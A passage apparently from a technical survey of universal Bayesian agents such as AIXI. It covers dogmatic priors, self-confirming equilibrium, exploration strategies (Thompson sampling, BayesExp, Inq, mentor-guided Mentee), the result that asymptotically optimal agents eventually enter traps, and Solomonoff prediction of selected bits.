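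If the agent can abandon B, a single try tells it everything. With probability 0.1 it has found a reward of 1 per step for good. Otherwise it loses one step's pay and goes back to A, which is then worth 0.6γ, where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. Trying B is therefore worth

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.6\,\gamma = 0.1 + 0.54\,\gamma$$

which exceeds 0.6 only if γ is greater than 0.5/0.54, or about 0.926. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 stays with A. At the next step it faces the same sum with the same numbers, since A's payments carry no information about B, and it stays again. If B in fact pays 1, the agent loses 0.4 per step forever.

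A more patient agent needs less confidence in B to try it. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, about 1.5% is enough. But if the odds against B are a million to one, as with the rigged machine above, trying B is worthwhile only for an agent whose horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is longer than about 1.6 million steps.

If B is a trap, so that an agent that finds no reward there cannot return to A, then trying B is worth 0.1 and staying with A is worth 0.6, whatever the discount factor. Trying B would make sense only if the agent's belief that B has a reward were above 0.6. Staying with A gives it no evidence about B, so its belief never rises that high.

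So the errors that last tend to be pessimistic. If the agent had overrated B, it would have tried B and discovered the mistake, though too late if B is a trap. Some agents explore on purpose to correct such pessimism.

### Does simplicity rescue the untried cases?

All these examples use a prior chosen to cause trouble. A natural reply is that a sensible Solomonoff prior favours simple laws, which also cover untried cases. Suppose an agent has pressed forty of the fifty buttons on a panel, but not number 43, and each one gave a reward. "Every button gives a reward" is a short hypothesis. "Every button except number 43 gives a reward" is longer, because it must specify one button of fifty, which takes nearly six bits, and then describe what that button does instead. The agent will therefore expect button 43 to give a reward, and it will be right if the world is as uniform as it looks. Hutter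 lists the ability to confirm universal hypotheses, which most classical continuous priors lack, among the merits of the universal prior, and a confirmed law of this kind also covers the buttons nobody has pressed.

I think this reply is right about a great many ordinary cases, but it has a weak foundation.

Dominance guarantees nothing about actions that are never taken, so any reason to trust a predictor's beliefs about them must come from the prior's weights. Sterkenburg doubts that these weights measure simplicity in any robust sense. The same family of priors results if the machine's random input comes from almost any computable source instead of fair coin flips, and short programs then don't necessarily have the highest probability.

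The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example of this difficulty. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Bleen is the same with the colours swapped. An English speaker sees an exception in "all emeralds are grue", but someone who grew up with grue and bleen sees one in "all emeralds are green", because green things are grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. A reference machine is a language in this sense, and which hypothesis counts as the exception depends on the machine's basic instructions.

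The grue puzzle is less serious for a passive predictor, because the date eventually arrives and the next emerald refutes either "green" or "grue". An exception tied to an action has no such date, so it may never be tested. Suppose the universal machine has a basic instruction for "pays on the left, jams on the right". That hypothesis then gets a high prior, and an agent that never presses right will never see evidence against it, even if it is false.

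Leike and Hutter discuss two attempts to restrict the choice to natural universal machines. In 2010, Markus Müller searched for a stable distribution over universal machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. The other approach requires short translation programs, in both directions, between a proposed machine and a trusted one. This rules out the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since one translation takes m bits, but it does much less against the dogmatic prior. The dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run the trusted one when ε is 0.01. The reverse translation needs little more than a description of the machine, the policy and ε, and a policy such as "always press left" is very short. This approach also still requires someone to choose the trusted machine.

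A proponent may answer that all reasonable machines agree in the long run, and may answer the charge that M is incomputable by saying that it can be approximated. Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that these two defences are incompatible, because no computable approximation has M's long-run behaviour. The first defence fails even for M itself when the beliefs are about untaken actions.

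The exception could also be real, and pressing the button could jam the machine. An agent that gives the jam odds of 1 to 32,768, because the clause takes 15 bits to specify, will press the button if the simple law predicts a better reward for doing so. It will learn that the exception was real only after it is trapped.

### Black ravens that never came

The counterexamples so far depend on particular machines. In *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found an effect that occurs on every machine, for branches of a passive sequence. Each symbol records whether one object is a raven and whether it is black. The hypothesis H is that no non-black raven ever appears. According to Nicod's criterion, a principle due to the philosopher Jean Nicod, seeing a black raven always supports H.

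Suppose M observes a computable sequence with no non-black ravens and infinitely many symbols other than black ravens, such as an endless row of green apples. At some late step t, the next symbol is an apple. What would M have believed about H if it had been a black raven instead?

By then M is nearly certain of the rule behind the sequence, and the black raven would eliminate every program that follows the rule. The remaining programs follow it up to step t and then break it. By the earlier bound on wrong symbols, their total weight is at most a constant times 2^(−K(t)). Some of them go on to print a non-black raven, and these have a weight of at least another positive constant times 2^(−K(t)). The factor 2^(−K(t)) cancels in the ratio, so after the imagined black raven the probability that H is false is at least some fixed positive number, no matter how late the step. Along the real sequence,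 M's belief in H approaches 1. So from some point on, M's belief in H would have fallen if a black raven had appeared at any step where the real sequence has something else.

Leike and Hutter design a machine that assigns probability 1/2 to an endless sequence of non-black non-ravens, 1/4 to an endless sequence of black ravens, and just under 1/4 to one black raven followed by endless non-black ravens. The remaining probability, ε, goes to the ordinary Solomonoff prior. Belief in H, the hypothesis that all ravens are black, starts at 75% or more. With ε at 1%, seeing a black raven at the first step cuts that belief to 53% at most, because it rules out the sequence of non-black non-ravens, which supplied most of the support for H.

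Rescaling M to M_norm does not help, because in the raven case M_norm improves on M only for the symbols that actually arrive. The result about counterfactual ravens holds for both, but it depends on the sequence being computable. If the source draws at random from the three permitted symbols, the competing terms shrink at the same rate, and whether the belief rises or falls depends on the machine and the symbols drawn.

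Leike and Hutter blame Nicod's principle for this, not M, and an example from the statistician I. J. Good supports them. One world contains 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. If a bird drawn at random is a black raven, that favours the second world, which has the white raven, by about ten to one. The example supports M's reasoning, but it doesn't show that M's belief about the branch is accurate, because here there is no true value for that belief to match.

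### Self-confirming equilibrium

The same phenomenon occurs in game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others would actually do, including in situations that never come up. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) weakens this requirement. Each player still responds optimally to their own beliefs, but those beliefs need to be right only along the path of play, the situations that the players' strategies actually bring about. If the players repeat the game, none of them ever sees anything that contradicts their beliefs.

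Fudenberg and Levine had learning in mind when they defined self-confirming equilibrium. Players see what their opponents do, but not what the opponents would have done at points that play did not reach. Fudenberg and Levine compare this with the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts and may settle on the wrong one. If the environment takes the place of the opponents, the agent that stays with A on a 10% belief in B and AIXI with a dogmatic prior are both in a self-confirming equilibrium.

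Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved a seemingly opposite result. Players in an infinitely repeated game start with beliefs about their opponents' strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. If those beliefs are compatible with the true strategies, a condition analogous to giving the truth positive prior weight, the players learn to predict future play accurately, and their play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium.

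The two results are compatible because the theorem is about behaviour. A player may wrongly fear that the opponent would punish some move, and so never make it. In a two-player game, another pair of strategies produces the same visible play but includes an opponent who really would punish the move, and that pair can be a Nash equilibrium. An observer of the game could not tell that the player's fear is false. Kalai and Lehrer's *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* studies such cases, in which the play that occurs matches what each player expected, so updating can only reinforce their beliefs. The play still approximates a Nash equilibrium if everyone sees every move.

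The argument assumes that players know their own payoffs, but the agent with two options does not know its own. Different assumptions about hypothetical strategies would not change B's payoff. In *Subjective Games and Equilibria* (1993), Kalai and Lehrer drop the assumption that players know the game, and they claim only that play converges to a subjective equilibrium. One of their examples is a single bandit player. Leike's thesis reaches a similar conclusion about unknown environments, where dogmatic priors can keep Bayesian players from acting optimally even in the long run.

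It has been hard to determine when false beliefs about unreached situations change the outcome of a known game. Fudenberg and Levine stated conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium, but Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to one of their theorems. Other work restricts the beliefs themselves. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that self-confirming equilibrium puts no prior restriction on players' beliefs off the path of play, so it leaves out players who use knowledge of their opponents' preferences to predict what they will do. Like M's preference for simple laws, such knowledge constrains beliefs about unobserved events through the prior, because the data cannot.

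In *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), Fudenberg and Levine later asked which false beliefs would survive if players were patient enough to experiment. Their example is the law of Hammurabi under which an accused person jumped into the river. If the accused drowned, this was taken as proof of guilt, and if the accused survived, the accuser was put to death. Suppose the guilty and the innocent are in fact equally likely to drown, so the belief behind the law is false. A simpler superstition is that lightning strikes criminals dead. Fudenberg and Levine argue that this belief would not last, because patient young people would commit a few crimes, see that nothing happened, and keep committing them.

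The river belief is harder to correct. Someone who experiments with crime is truthfully accused, risks drowning, and learns that crime is not worth the risk. To expose the superstition, an accuser would have to accuse someone innocent and see whether they drown. But accusers act only after a crime, and crimes are rare, so an accuser who tried this would wait a long time for a chance to use the result. Even a very patient accuser may rationally never try it. Testing the belief takes two departures from normal behavior, a crime and then a false accusation, and nobody has enough reason to make both.

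## Exploration: theorems and simulations

An agent cannot correct a belief that it never tests, so its beliefs about untaken actions depend on how it explores. In 2004 Hutter conjectured that AIXI explores enough by itself, and that in the long run it acts optimally on average in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. The key idea of his proof, according to Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

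### Why AIXI stops

Leike proves the version that Orseau (2013) published in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*. Suppose the left button gives a reward of 0.5 per press, and the right button starts a period with no rewards, after which the machine works as before. If the agent presses right at step t, the period is long enough that the rewards after it carry less than 1/t of the discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the period lasts 459 steps after a press at step 100 and 688 steps after a press at step 1,000.

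Suppose AIXI presses right infinitely often. Each time it is about to do so, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t. Its estimate of that value converges to the truth, so at those moments the estimate must approach zero. But the true environment is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below its prior weight w. In that environment, always pressing left is worth 0.5. AIXI follows the policy with the highest estimated value, so its estimate can never fall below w/2. This contradiction means AIXI presses right only finitely many times.

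Another environment behaves the same way until AIXI's last right press, after which the right button gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI has the same history in this environment, so it keeps pressing left and gets half the reward it could at every later step. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". This argument works for every prior that gives all computable environments positive weight, whereas the dogmatic prior requires a specially built reference machine.

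*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example simple enough to calculate. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action's reward staying at 0 forever, 1/4 to its being 1 from step 0, 1/12 from step 1, 1/24 from step 2, and so on. Its discount factor is 0.9. At step 0, trying the second action is worth at least 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.59. Always taking the first action is worth only 0.5, so the agent explores.

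Suppose the agent tries again at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the action will ever give a reward is then 1/103, and another try is worth at most 1/103 + (102/103) × 0.45, or about 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent loses 0.5 per step from then on. By the same arithmetic, a single failure at step 8 or later is enough to end its exploration.

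### What it means to become optimal

Lattimore and Hutter measure an agent by the gap between the best possible value and the value of its own policy π, both calculated from the history it has reached:

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$$

A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero with probability one in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far goes to zero, and asymptotically optimal in mean if the expected gap goes to zero. AIXI fails all three in Orseau's environment, where the gap stays at 0.5.

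A machine with one arm that always pays 1 and another that never pays shows the difference between strong and weak optimality. A policy that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does so only 20 times in the first million steps. Its average gap goes to zero, so it is weakly optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the gap is at least 0.1 whenever it pulls the bad arm, so it is not strongly optimal.

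Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments if the discount function is computable. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives none. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop choosing "down" for stretches that cover a quarter of the discount weight, about 29 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, because each one puts the policy's value at least 1/8 below the optimum. One can then construct another environment in which, from that point on, such a stretch unlocks a reward of 1 forever, which the policy never finds.

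Weak optimality is possible for some discount functions. If the effective horizon grows in proportion to the steps already taken, each adequate exploration takes a fixed fraction of the steps so far, and no deterministic policy is weakly optimal. Under geometric discounting, in which each reward counts a fixed fraction of the one before, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent. It goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments and acts on the first one that fits its history. At step k, with probability 1/k, it starts a burst of about log k random actions.

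On average, these bursts take up fewer than 200 of the first million steps. They have to get longer over time, because reaching a reward can require a longer sequence of actions than any fixed burst covers. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99% of the weight, and the bursts reach that length only at about step 10¹⁹⁹. The theorem is about the limit and doesn't cover any lifetime an agent could have.

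Isolated random actions are not enough for exploration. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent exploring with probability 1/t may miss something visible only at exponentially spaced steps. If those steps are 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expected number of explorations at them is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to one.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores by acting on a randomly chosen hypothesis. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study a version that repeats two steps:

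1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities given by the current weights.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.

This agent is provably asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The environments may be random and partly hidden and may contain traps.

The true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns what the best policy leads to. If a false hypothesis predicts a higher reward from some other policy, the agent eventually draws that hypothesis, tries the policy and learns that the prediction is wrong. The agent can overcome a bad prior in the same way. If the odds are a million to one against the hypothesis that the right button gives a reward, the agent needs about a million draws to test it. At 459 steps per draw, that is about 460 million steps.

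Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In one counterexample, an agent can earn 0.5 per step or press a second button twice in a row to see whether a better reward has been unlocked. For every k, there is a hypothesis that the reward becomes available after step k, so the agent has to keep checking. If the reward is still locked, the agent would do better to turn back after the first press, but it is committed to its sampled policy and presses again. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is then at least 0.045 below optimal, and with probability one this happens infinitely often.

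The agent's beliefs about untaken actions can also stay wrong. Suppose the left button pays 0.5, and a third button pays either 0.1 or 0.3. The left button pays more under both hypotheses, so the agent never presses the third, and its odds between 0.1 and 0.3 never change. This error is harmless, because knowing the third button's payoff would not change the agent's choice. Leike and colleagues point out more generally that the agent explores only policies that are optimal under some hypothesis, and that in some classes this does not make its off-policy predictions accurate.

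Thompson sampling can lose reward by exploring. In an example from the same paper, there are n possible slot machines, each with n + 1 arms. Arm 1 always pays 1 − ε. On each machine, one of the other arms pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. If ε is small enough relative to the discount factor, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls arm 1, while Thompson sampling tries n/2 arms on average before it finds the best one. With 1,000 machines, an ε of 0.05 and 1,000 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent earns 50 less than the maximum and Thompson sampling earns about 500 less.

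A guarantee about total reward needs further assumptions. In an environment with traps, regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start, can grow in proportion to time. Leike and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than time if the environment is recoverable, the discount weights are positive and decreasing, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. An environment is recoverable if an agent that behaves badly and then switches to the best policy loses less and less by having started late. Recoverability is demanding under geometric discounting, because the effective horizon stays fixed and recovery must become faster over time.

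### Agents that seek information

A knowledge-seeking agent ignores reward and chooses the policy from which it expects to learn most. One version measures learning by information gain, which is the KL divergence between the weights after a new stretch of history h′ and the weights before it:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_\nu w_\nu(hh')\,\log_2\frac{w_\nu(hh')}{w_\nu(h)}$$

The agent averages the information gain over the stretches of observations its mixture predicts. If the right button is equally likely to pay or to jam the machine, pressing it yields one bit. If the odds are a million to one, it yields about 0.00002 bits. That is still more than zero, so the agent presses right at once if it can learn nothing more from the left button.

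The total expected gain cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, which is the agent's initial uncertainty in bits, so the convergence proofs need a prior with finite entropy. The weights 2^(−K(ν)) have infinite entropy, because by dominance they give the n-th hypothesis in a list at least a constant fraction of 1/(n(log n)²), which decreases too slowly for the entropy to be finite. Doubling the exponent, to 2^(−2K(ν)), makes the entropy finite and keeps every weight positive.

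Leike draws on a theorem that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2013 about the information-seeking agent. The theorem implies that the mixture's estimate of every policy's value converges to the true value, whether or not the agent follows that policy. The agent thus achieves the off-policy learning that AIXI lacks, but it does not seek reward.

An agent cannot get both by exploring in this way until some step and then switching to AIXI's policy. Leike explains that to know when to switch, it would need to compare its estimates with the true environment, which it does not know. BayesExp, which Lattimore defined in 2013, keeps switching back and forth instead. It follows the Bayes-optimal policy until the expected information gain over one horizon exceeds a threshold, then seeks information for a whole horizon. The threshold slowly falls to zero. BayesExp is weakly optimal if the horizon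 never shrinks and if the horizon divided by the threshold grows more slowly than time.

The bursts become rare because there is only a finite amount of information to gain. With a prior entropy of 20 bits and a threshold of 0.1 bits, there are at most 200 bursts on average across the environments in the mixture. For a particular environment with weight w, the limit is 1/w times as high.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) settled the open question of whether any policy could be strongly optimal by introducing an agent called Inq. The result requires a bounded effective horizon, which geometric discounting provides. Inq considers information-seeking expeditions of every length and explores with a probability that rises with their expected information gain. The impossibility theorem does not apply because Inq's policy is random. The value of a random policy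 averages over its future random choices, so its gap from the optimal value can vanish as the probability of exploring approaches zero, even if that probability never reaches zero. Inq also avoids the flaw in Thompson sampling because it draws again at every step and never commits to finishing an expedition.

The proof includes an exact statement about untaken actions. For every number of steps m, every plan α for the next m steps and every history of that length,

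$$P_\mu^{\alpha}(h_{t:t+m-1} \mid h_{<t}) - P_\xi^{\alpha}(h_{t:t+m-1} \mid h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability one. On the left, the first term is the true probability of that history if the agent follows the plan, and the second is the mixture's prediction. Inq therefore ends up with correct beliefs about what any plan would lead to, over any fixed number of steps, from where it currently is.

This does not cover plans the agent could have started earlier. If Inq pressed left at step 5, the theorem does not imply that it will ever correctly predict what pressing right then would have done. Traps make this limitation severe. Once the right button has jammed the machine, every plan leads to the same empty percepts, which the agent can easily predict. The condition then holds even though the agent may have learned nothing about the rest of its environment.

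A simpler strategy is optimism, which means acting on a hypothesis that promises a high reward until the evidence refutes it. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that this works for finite and compact classes of environments, which are much smaller than the class of all computable environments.

### Exploration potential

Information-seeking agents also learn things that do not matter for reward. Leike gives the example of three slot machines that pay 0.6, 0.5 and −1 on average, with the same amount of noise. A pull of the third machine is as informative as a pull of either of the others, so an information-seeking agent keeps pulling it long after it is obviously the worst.

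Leike therefore proposes a measure that only counts what is relevant to choosing well. Let $\pi^*_\nu$ be the best policy in environment ν, and let $\hat V$ be the agent's estimate of a policy's value. The exploration potential is

$$\mathrm{EP}(h) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu(h)\,\big|V_\nu^{\pi^*_\nu}(h) - \hat V^{\pi^*_\nu}(h)\big|$$

For each hypothesis, this takes the policy that would be best if the hypothesis were true and measures how far the agent's estimate of that policy's value is from the value the hypothesis implies.

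The earlier agent gives equal odds to the right button paying 0.9 and jamming the machine. If the right button pays, always pressing it is best and worth 0.9, but the agent estimates that policy's value at 0.45. If it jams the machine, always pressing left is best, and the agent correctly estimates that policy's value at 0.5. The exploration potential is 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, and pressing the right button once would bring it to zero. The third button, which pays 0.1 or 0.3, adds nothing to it.

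Exploration potential, EP(h), limits how much the agent can lose. If the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, its gap is at most its error about its own policy plus EP(h) divided by the weight of the true environment. Here, if the right button pays, the limit is 0.225/0.5 = 0.45, and the actual gap is 0.4. A small exploration potential does not guarantee a small gap. If the agent gives the hypothesis that the right button pays a probability of one in a million, the potential is only about 0.0000009, but the gap is still 0.4 if the button does pay. For the bound to show that the gap vanishes, the potential must go to zero, and it never changes for an agent that never presses right.

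Leike proves two theorems about exploration potential. If the potential goes to zero and the agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges, then the policy with the highest estimated value becomes optimal. Conversely, if a policy is asymptotically optimal in mean, its exploration potential goes to zero in probability, provided that each environment has a strongly unique optimal policy. This condition rules out policies that do nearly as well as the best one while taking different actions. When it holds, an agent that learns to act optimally must have accurate value estimates for every policy that is optimal under some hypothesis whose weight does not vanish, but its beliefs about all other policies can remain wrong.

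### The cost of trying everything

All these notions of optimality compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. Once the agent is in a trap, even the best policy does no better, so the gap is zero. Asymptotic optimality therefore gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. Leike and colleagues note that it even forces the agent to explore them, since any of them might contain a large reward.

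Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove this formally. They consider an agent that is strongly optimal in every computable environment, and they assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value does not come arbitrarily close to the maximum again and again. They first prove that if a recognisable situation recurs forever, the agent will carry out every computable plan of any fixed length from that situation infinitely often.

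Suppose instead that the agent carried out the plan only seven times. There is a computable environment that matches the true one until the agent carries out the plan an eighth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. In that environment, the agent would have the same history and pass up the maximum reward every time the situation recurred, so it would not be optimal. The assumption about heaven matters because an agent that already earns close to the maximum loses little by ignoring this possibility. Orseau's proof relies on a similar environment, whose rewards improve after the agent stops exploring, but in that proof the agent ignores the possibility.

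Now suppose that some plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving 459 tries is below 1%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero, so the agent can survive forever only if such opportunities stop arising. Under the theorem, any given event therefore either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent, with probability one. The result is slightly weaker for a weakly optimal agent, where the event either happens or opportunities for it no longer arise at a steady rate.

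When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. The word would not fit a chess program, which cannot destroy itself anyway, but they argue that it fits a person or an autopilot, which could lose the ability to cause its own destruction only by losing most of its other abilities. They leave the definition of destruction open because the theorem holds for any event.

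The theorem requires the class to include every computable environment. If an agent could rule out heavens hidden behind dangerous plans, it would have no reason to try those plans. Many proofs in reinforcement learning assume ergodicity instead, which rules out permanent mistakes. Cohen and colleagues object that an algorithm designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically where the assumption is false.

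An alternative is to give up on asymptotic optimality and accept that AIXI stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues find this caution reasonable, and one of them gives the example of wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never testing it. However, this caution depends on the prior, and an agent whose prior makes a real trap seem unlikely will still walk into it.

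### Exploring through a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, perhaps a human. Mentee keeps one set of weights over environments and another over policies the mentor might be following. At each step it either takes the action with the highest expected reward or lets the mentor choose. The probability of letting the mentor choose depends on how much information Mentee expects to gain by following the mentor for various lengths of time, much as in Inq.

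If the horizon is bounded and both priors have finite entropy, the probability of deferring goes to zero, and Mentee's value in the limit is at least that of the mentor's policy. Mentee's predictions converge for its own policy and for the mentor's. The theorems guarantee nothing about actions that neither takes.

This gap matters because Mentee still acts on its own beliefs when it is not deferring. Suppose a mentor knows that the right button jams the machine and always presses left. Mentee updates its weights over policies and environments independently, so watching the mentor avoid the right button does not change its beliefs about that button. If the left button gives a reward of 0.5 and Mentee assigns a 60% chance to the right one giving 0.9, it expects 0.54 from pressing right, so it presses right. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalisation could lead Mentee to destruction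 in this way, and they guarantee only that its exploration is as safe as the mentor.

Vanessa Kosoy studied a more cautious agent in environments with a finite number of fully visible states. The agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take it there, so it never relies on a belief about an untried action. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret is finite.

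### Simulations

Simulations of small agents can show how they behave long before the limit. The simplest use bandit problems. Leike used four arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and tracked the exploration potential of several algorithms. It takes about 20 to 80 steps to tell the first two arms apart reliably. The policy that always pulls the best arm gets the most reward, but its exploration potential barely falls because it learns nothing about the other three.

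An algorithm called MinEP is at the opposite extreme. At each step it chooses the arm that it expects to reduce the exploration potential most, and by this measure it explores more than any of the others. Its regret is also fairly low, because it concentrates on the promising arms. After 10,000 steps it does better than UCB1, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's estimate, but worse than Thompson sampling. Leike warns that MinEP is generally not a good way to earn reward in more complex environments.

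Cohen and colleagues used the AIXIjs software to compare Mentee with Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq on a 10×10 grid. Some cells are walls. Others contain dispensers, which give a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and are at least five moves from the start. Each cell has a 20% chance of being a trap, which gives a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knows where the traps are and avoids them, but otherwise moves at random.

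The agent starts with equal probabilities that each cell is empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. It treats the cells as independent, so finding thirty safe cells does not make it think the thirty-first is any safer. If the agent knows nothing about a cell, it expects a reward of at most 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.25 × 30, or about −6.9 per step, from entering it. An agent that only maximised expected reward would therefore never enter such a cell, and the exploring agents do so only because their exploration rules make them. At the true trap rate, a path through five unvisited cells avoids every trap about one time in three.

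Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than the three exploring agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps, and this share fell only slowly.

The ranking reverses the order of the theorems' guarantees. Inq has the strongest guarantee, Thompson sampling and BayesExp have weaker ones, and Mentee is only guaranteed to match a mentor who wanders at random. But the average reward includes the losses from falling into a trap, which asymptotic optimality ignores. The experiment also differs from the theory because all the agents planned only six steps ahead, which covers about 6% of the discount weight at their discount factor of 0.99, and estimated the best plan from 1,200 random samples.

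Mentee's success did not come from accurate beliefs about the cells it avoided. The mentor never enters a trap, so a cell it repeatedly passes without entering is probably dangerous. Mentee cannot infer this, because its beliefs about the mentor's choices do not affect its beliefs about the grid.

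## Proofs about selected bits: learning a rule when the other bits are arbitrary

The convergence proofs assume that the true source is one of the predictor's hypotheses, but in many situations only part of the data follows a rule. In the simplest case, which Hutter listed as an open problem in 2009, every even bit of a binary sequence copies the odd bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11 00, and no computable process generates the odd bits. They might record, for example, which programs eventually halt. Hutter remarks that any child would soon notice the pattern and predict the even bits perfectly. Nobody knew then whether a Solomonoff predictor would do the same.

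Online classification has the same form. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, describe a learner that receives images of characters one at a time, guesses which character each image shows, and then sees the right answer. Writing each image followed by its label turns this into sequence prediction. The label usually depends on the image in a fairly simple way, but the images may not come from any simple, or even computable, process. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is easy, but a realistic probability distribution over films would be very complex, and it is not even clear what "realistic" would mean. The odd bits could also be an agent's actions, and the bits that follow a rule could be its percepts.

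In all these cases a rule f takes the string so far and outputs either the next bit or nothing. The selected bits are the ones that f outputs, and the other bits may be arbitrary.

### Why dominance alone does not settle it

Solomonoff's theorem requires a computable source, but the sequence itself can be incomputable. If the odd bits are fair coin flips, the sequence is almost surely incomputable, yet "flip a coin, then copy" fully describes its source. If that description takes 20 bits, the earlier limit of 13.9 on the total error applies. The theorem does not apply when no computable process generates the odd bits, because the sequence then has no computable source.

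Dominance still holds because it applies to each string separately. A predictor's loss on a bit is the natural logarithm of one over the probability it gave to that bit. Sterkenburg explains that a universal mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in its class by at most a constant, on any sequence. For example, one predictor gives every odd bit probability one half and gives probability one to each even bit matching the bit before it. Over 1,000 pairs that follow this rule, its loss is 693 nats, all from the odd bits. If specifying this predictor takes 20 bits, or about 14 nats, M's total loss is at most 707 nats.

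If M also lost 693 nats on the odd bits, it could lose at most 14 on the even ones. But M might do better than chance on the odd bits. If its average loss there were 0.5 nats, the bound would allow a loss of about 0.2 nats on every even bit, however long the sequence. A loss of 0.2 nats means giving the right bit a probability of about 0.8.

A better rival would predict the odd bits exactly as M does and copy on the even ones. It would have no loss on the even bits, so dominance would limit M's total loss there to a constant. But this rival is not among M's hypotheses. A program can approximate M(x) from below, but a predicted probability is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate all these ratios from below.

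### Cutting programs at their first mistake

Lattimore and colleagues found a way around this for M_norm. Their theorem applies to any total rule f, meaning one whose program halts on every string. If f specifies a bit at infinitely many positions in a sequence, and the sequence matches f at all of them, then M_norm's probability for the right bit at those positions goes to one. This holds whatever the other bits are and whichever reference machine is used.

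The proof limits the weight of the programs that get a selected bit wrong. Let x be the string just before a selected position, b the right bit and b̄ the wrong one. A program that prints x and then b̄ could normally print more bits as the machine reads more of its input. Lattimore and colleagues cut off every program's output right after the first bit that contradicts f, which a procedure can find because f always halts. Every program that printed x and then b̄ now prints exactly that string, whatever else is on the input tape.

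Programs that stop have little weight. Let m(x) be the probability that a universal machine fed coin flips prints exactly x and halts. The values of m add up to at most one over all strings of every length together, whereas M can spread a total of nearly one over the strings of each length separately. Up to a constant factor, m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)). The programs that Lattimore and colleagues have cut therefore have a total weight of at most a constant times m(xb̄). Changing the last bit of a string alters its complexity by at most a constant, so m(xb̄) is in turn at most a constant times m(xb), and

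$$M_{norm}(\bar b \mid x) \;\le\; c\,\frac{m(xb)}{M(xb)}$$

where c depends on the rule but not on the position.

The proof then requires the ratio m/M to go to zero along every infinite sequence. For a sequence of zeros, M stays above a positive constant because the program that prints zeros forever always contributes to it, while m falls towards zero because a program that halts after n zeros must specify n. For a sequence of coin flips, M and m both shrink, but m shrinks faster because a halting program must also specify where to stop.

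The claim is much harder to prove for arbitrary sequences. Lattimore and colleagues did not prove it themselves but relied on a 2010 note by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky, cited as a private communication. Andreev and Kumok (2014) state the same result in a paper on the sum of these ratios along a sequence and thank Miller for a copy of the note, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version. The main theorem about selected bits therefore depended for fifteen years on a proof that most readers could not check.

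The rule has to halt on every prefix of the actual sequence, but not on every string. Suppose a sequence lists programs, each followed by the first bit of its output. The rule "run the program and predict its first output bit" would run forever on some other strings, but it always halts on this sequence, and M_norm learns it.

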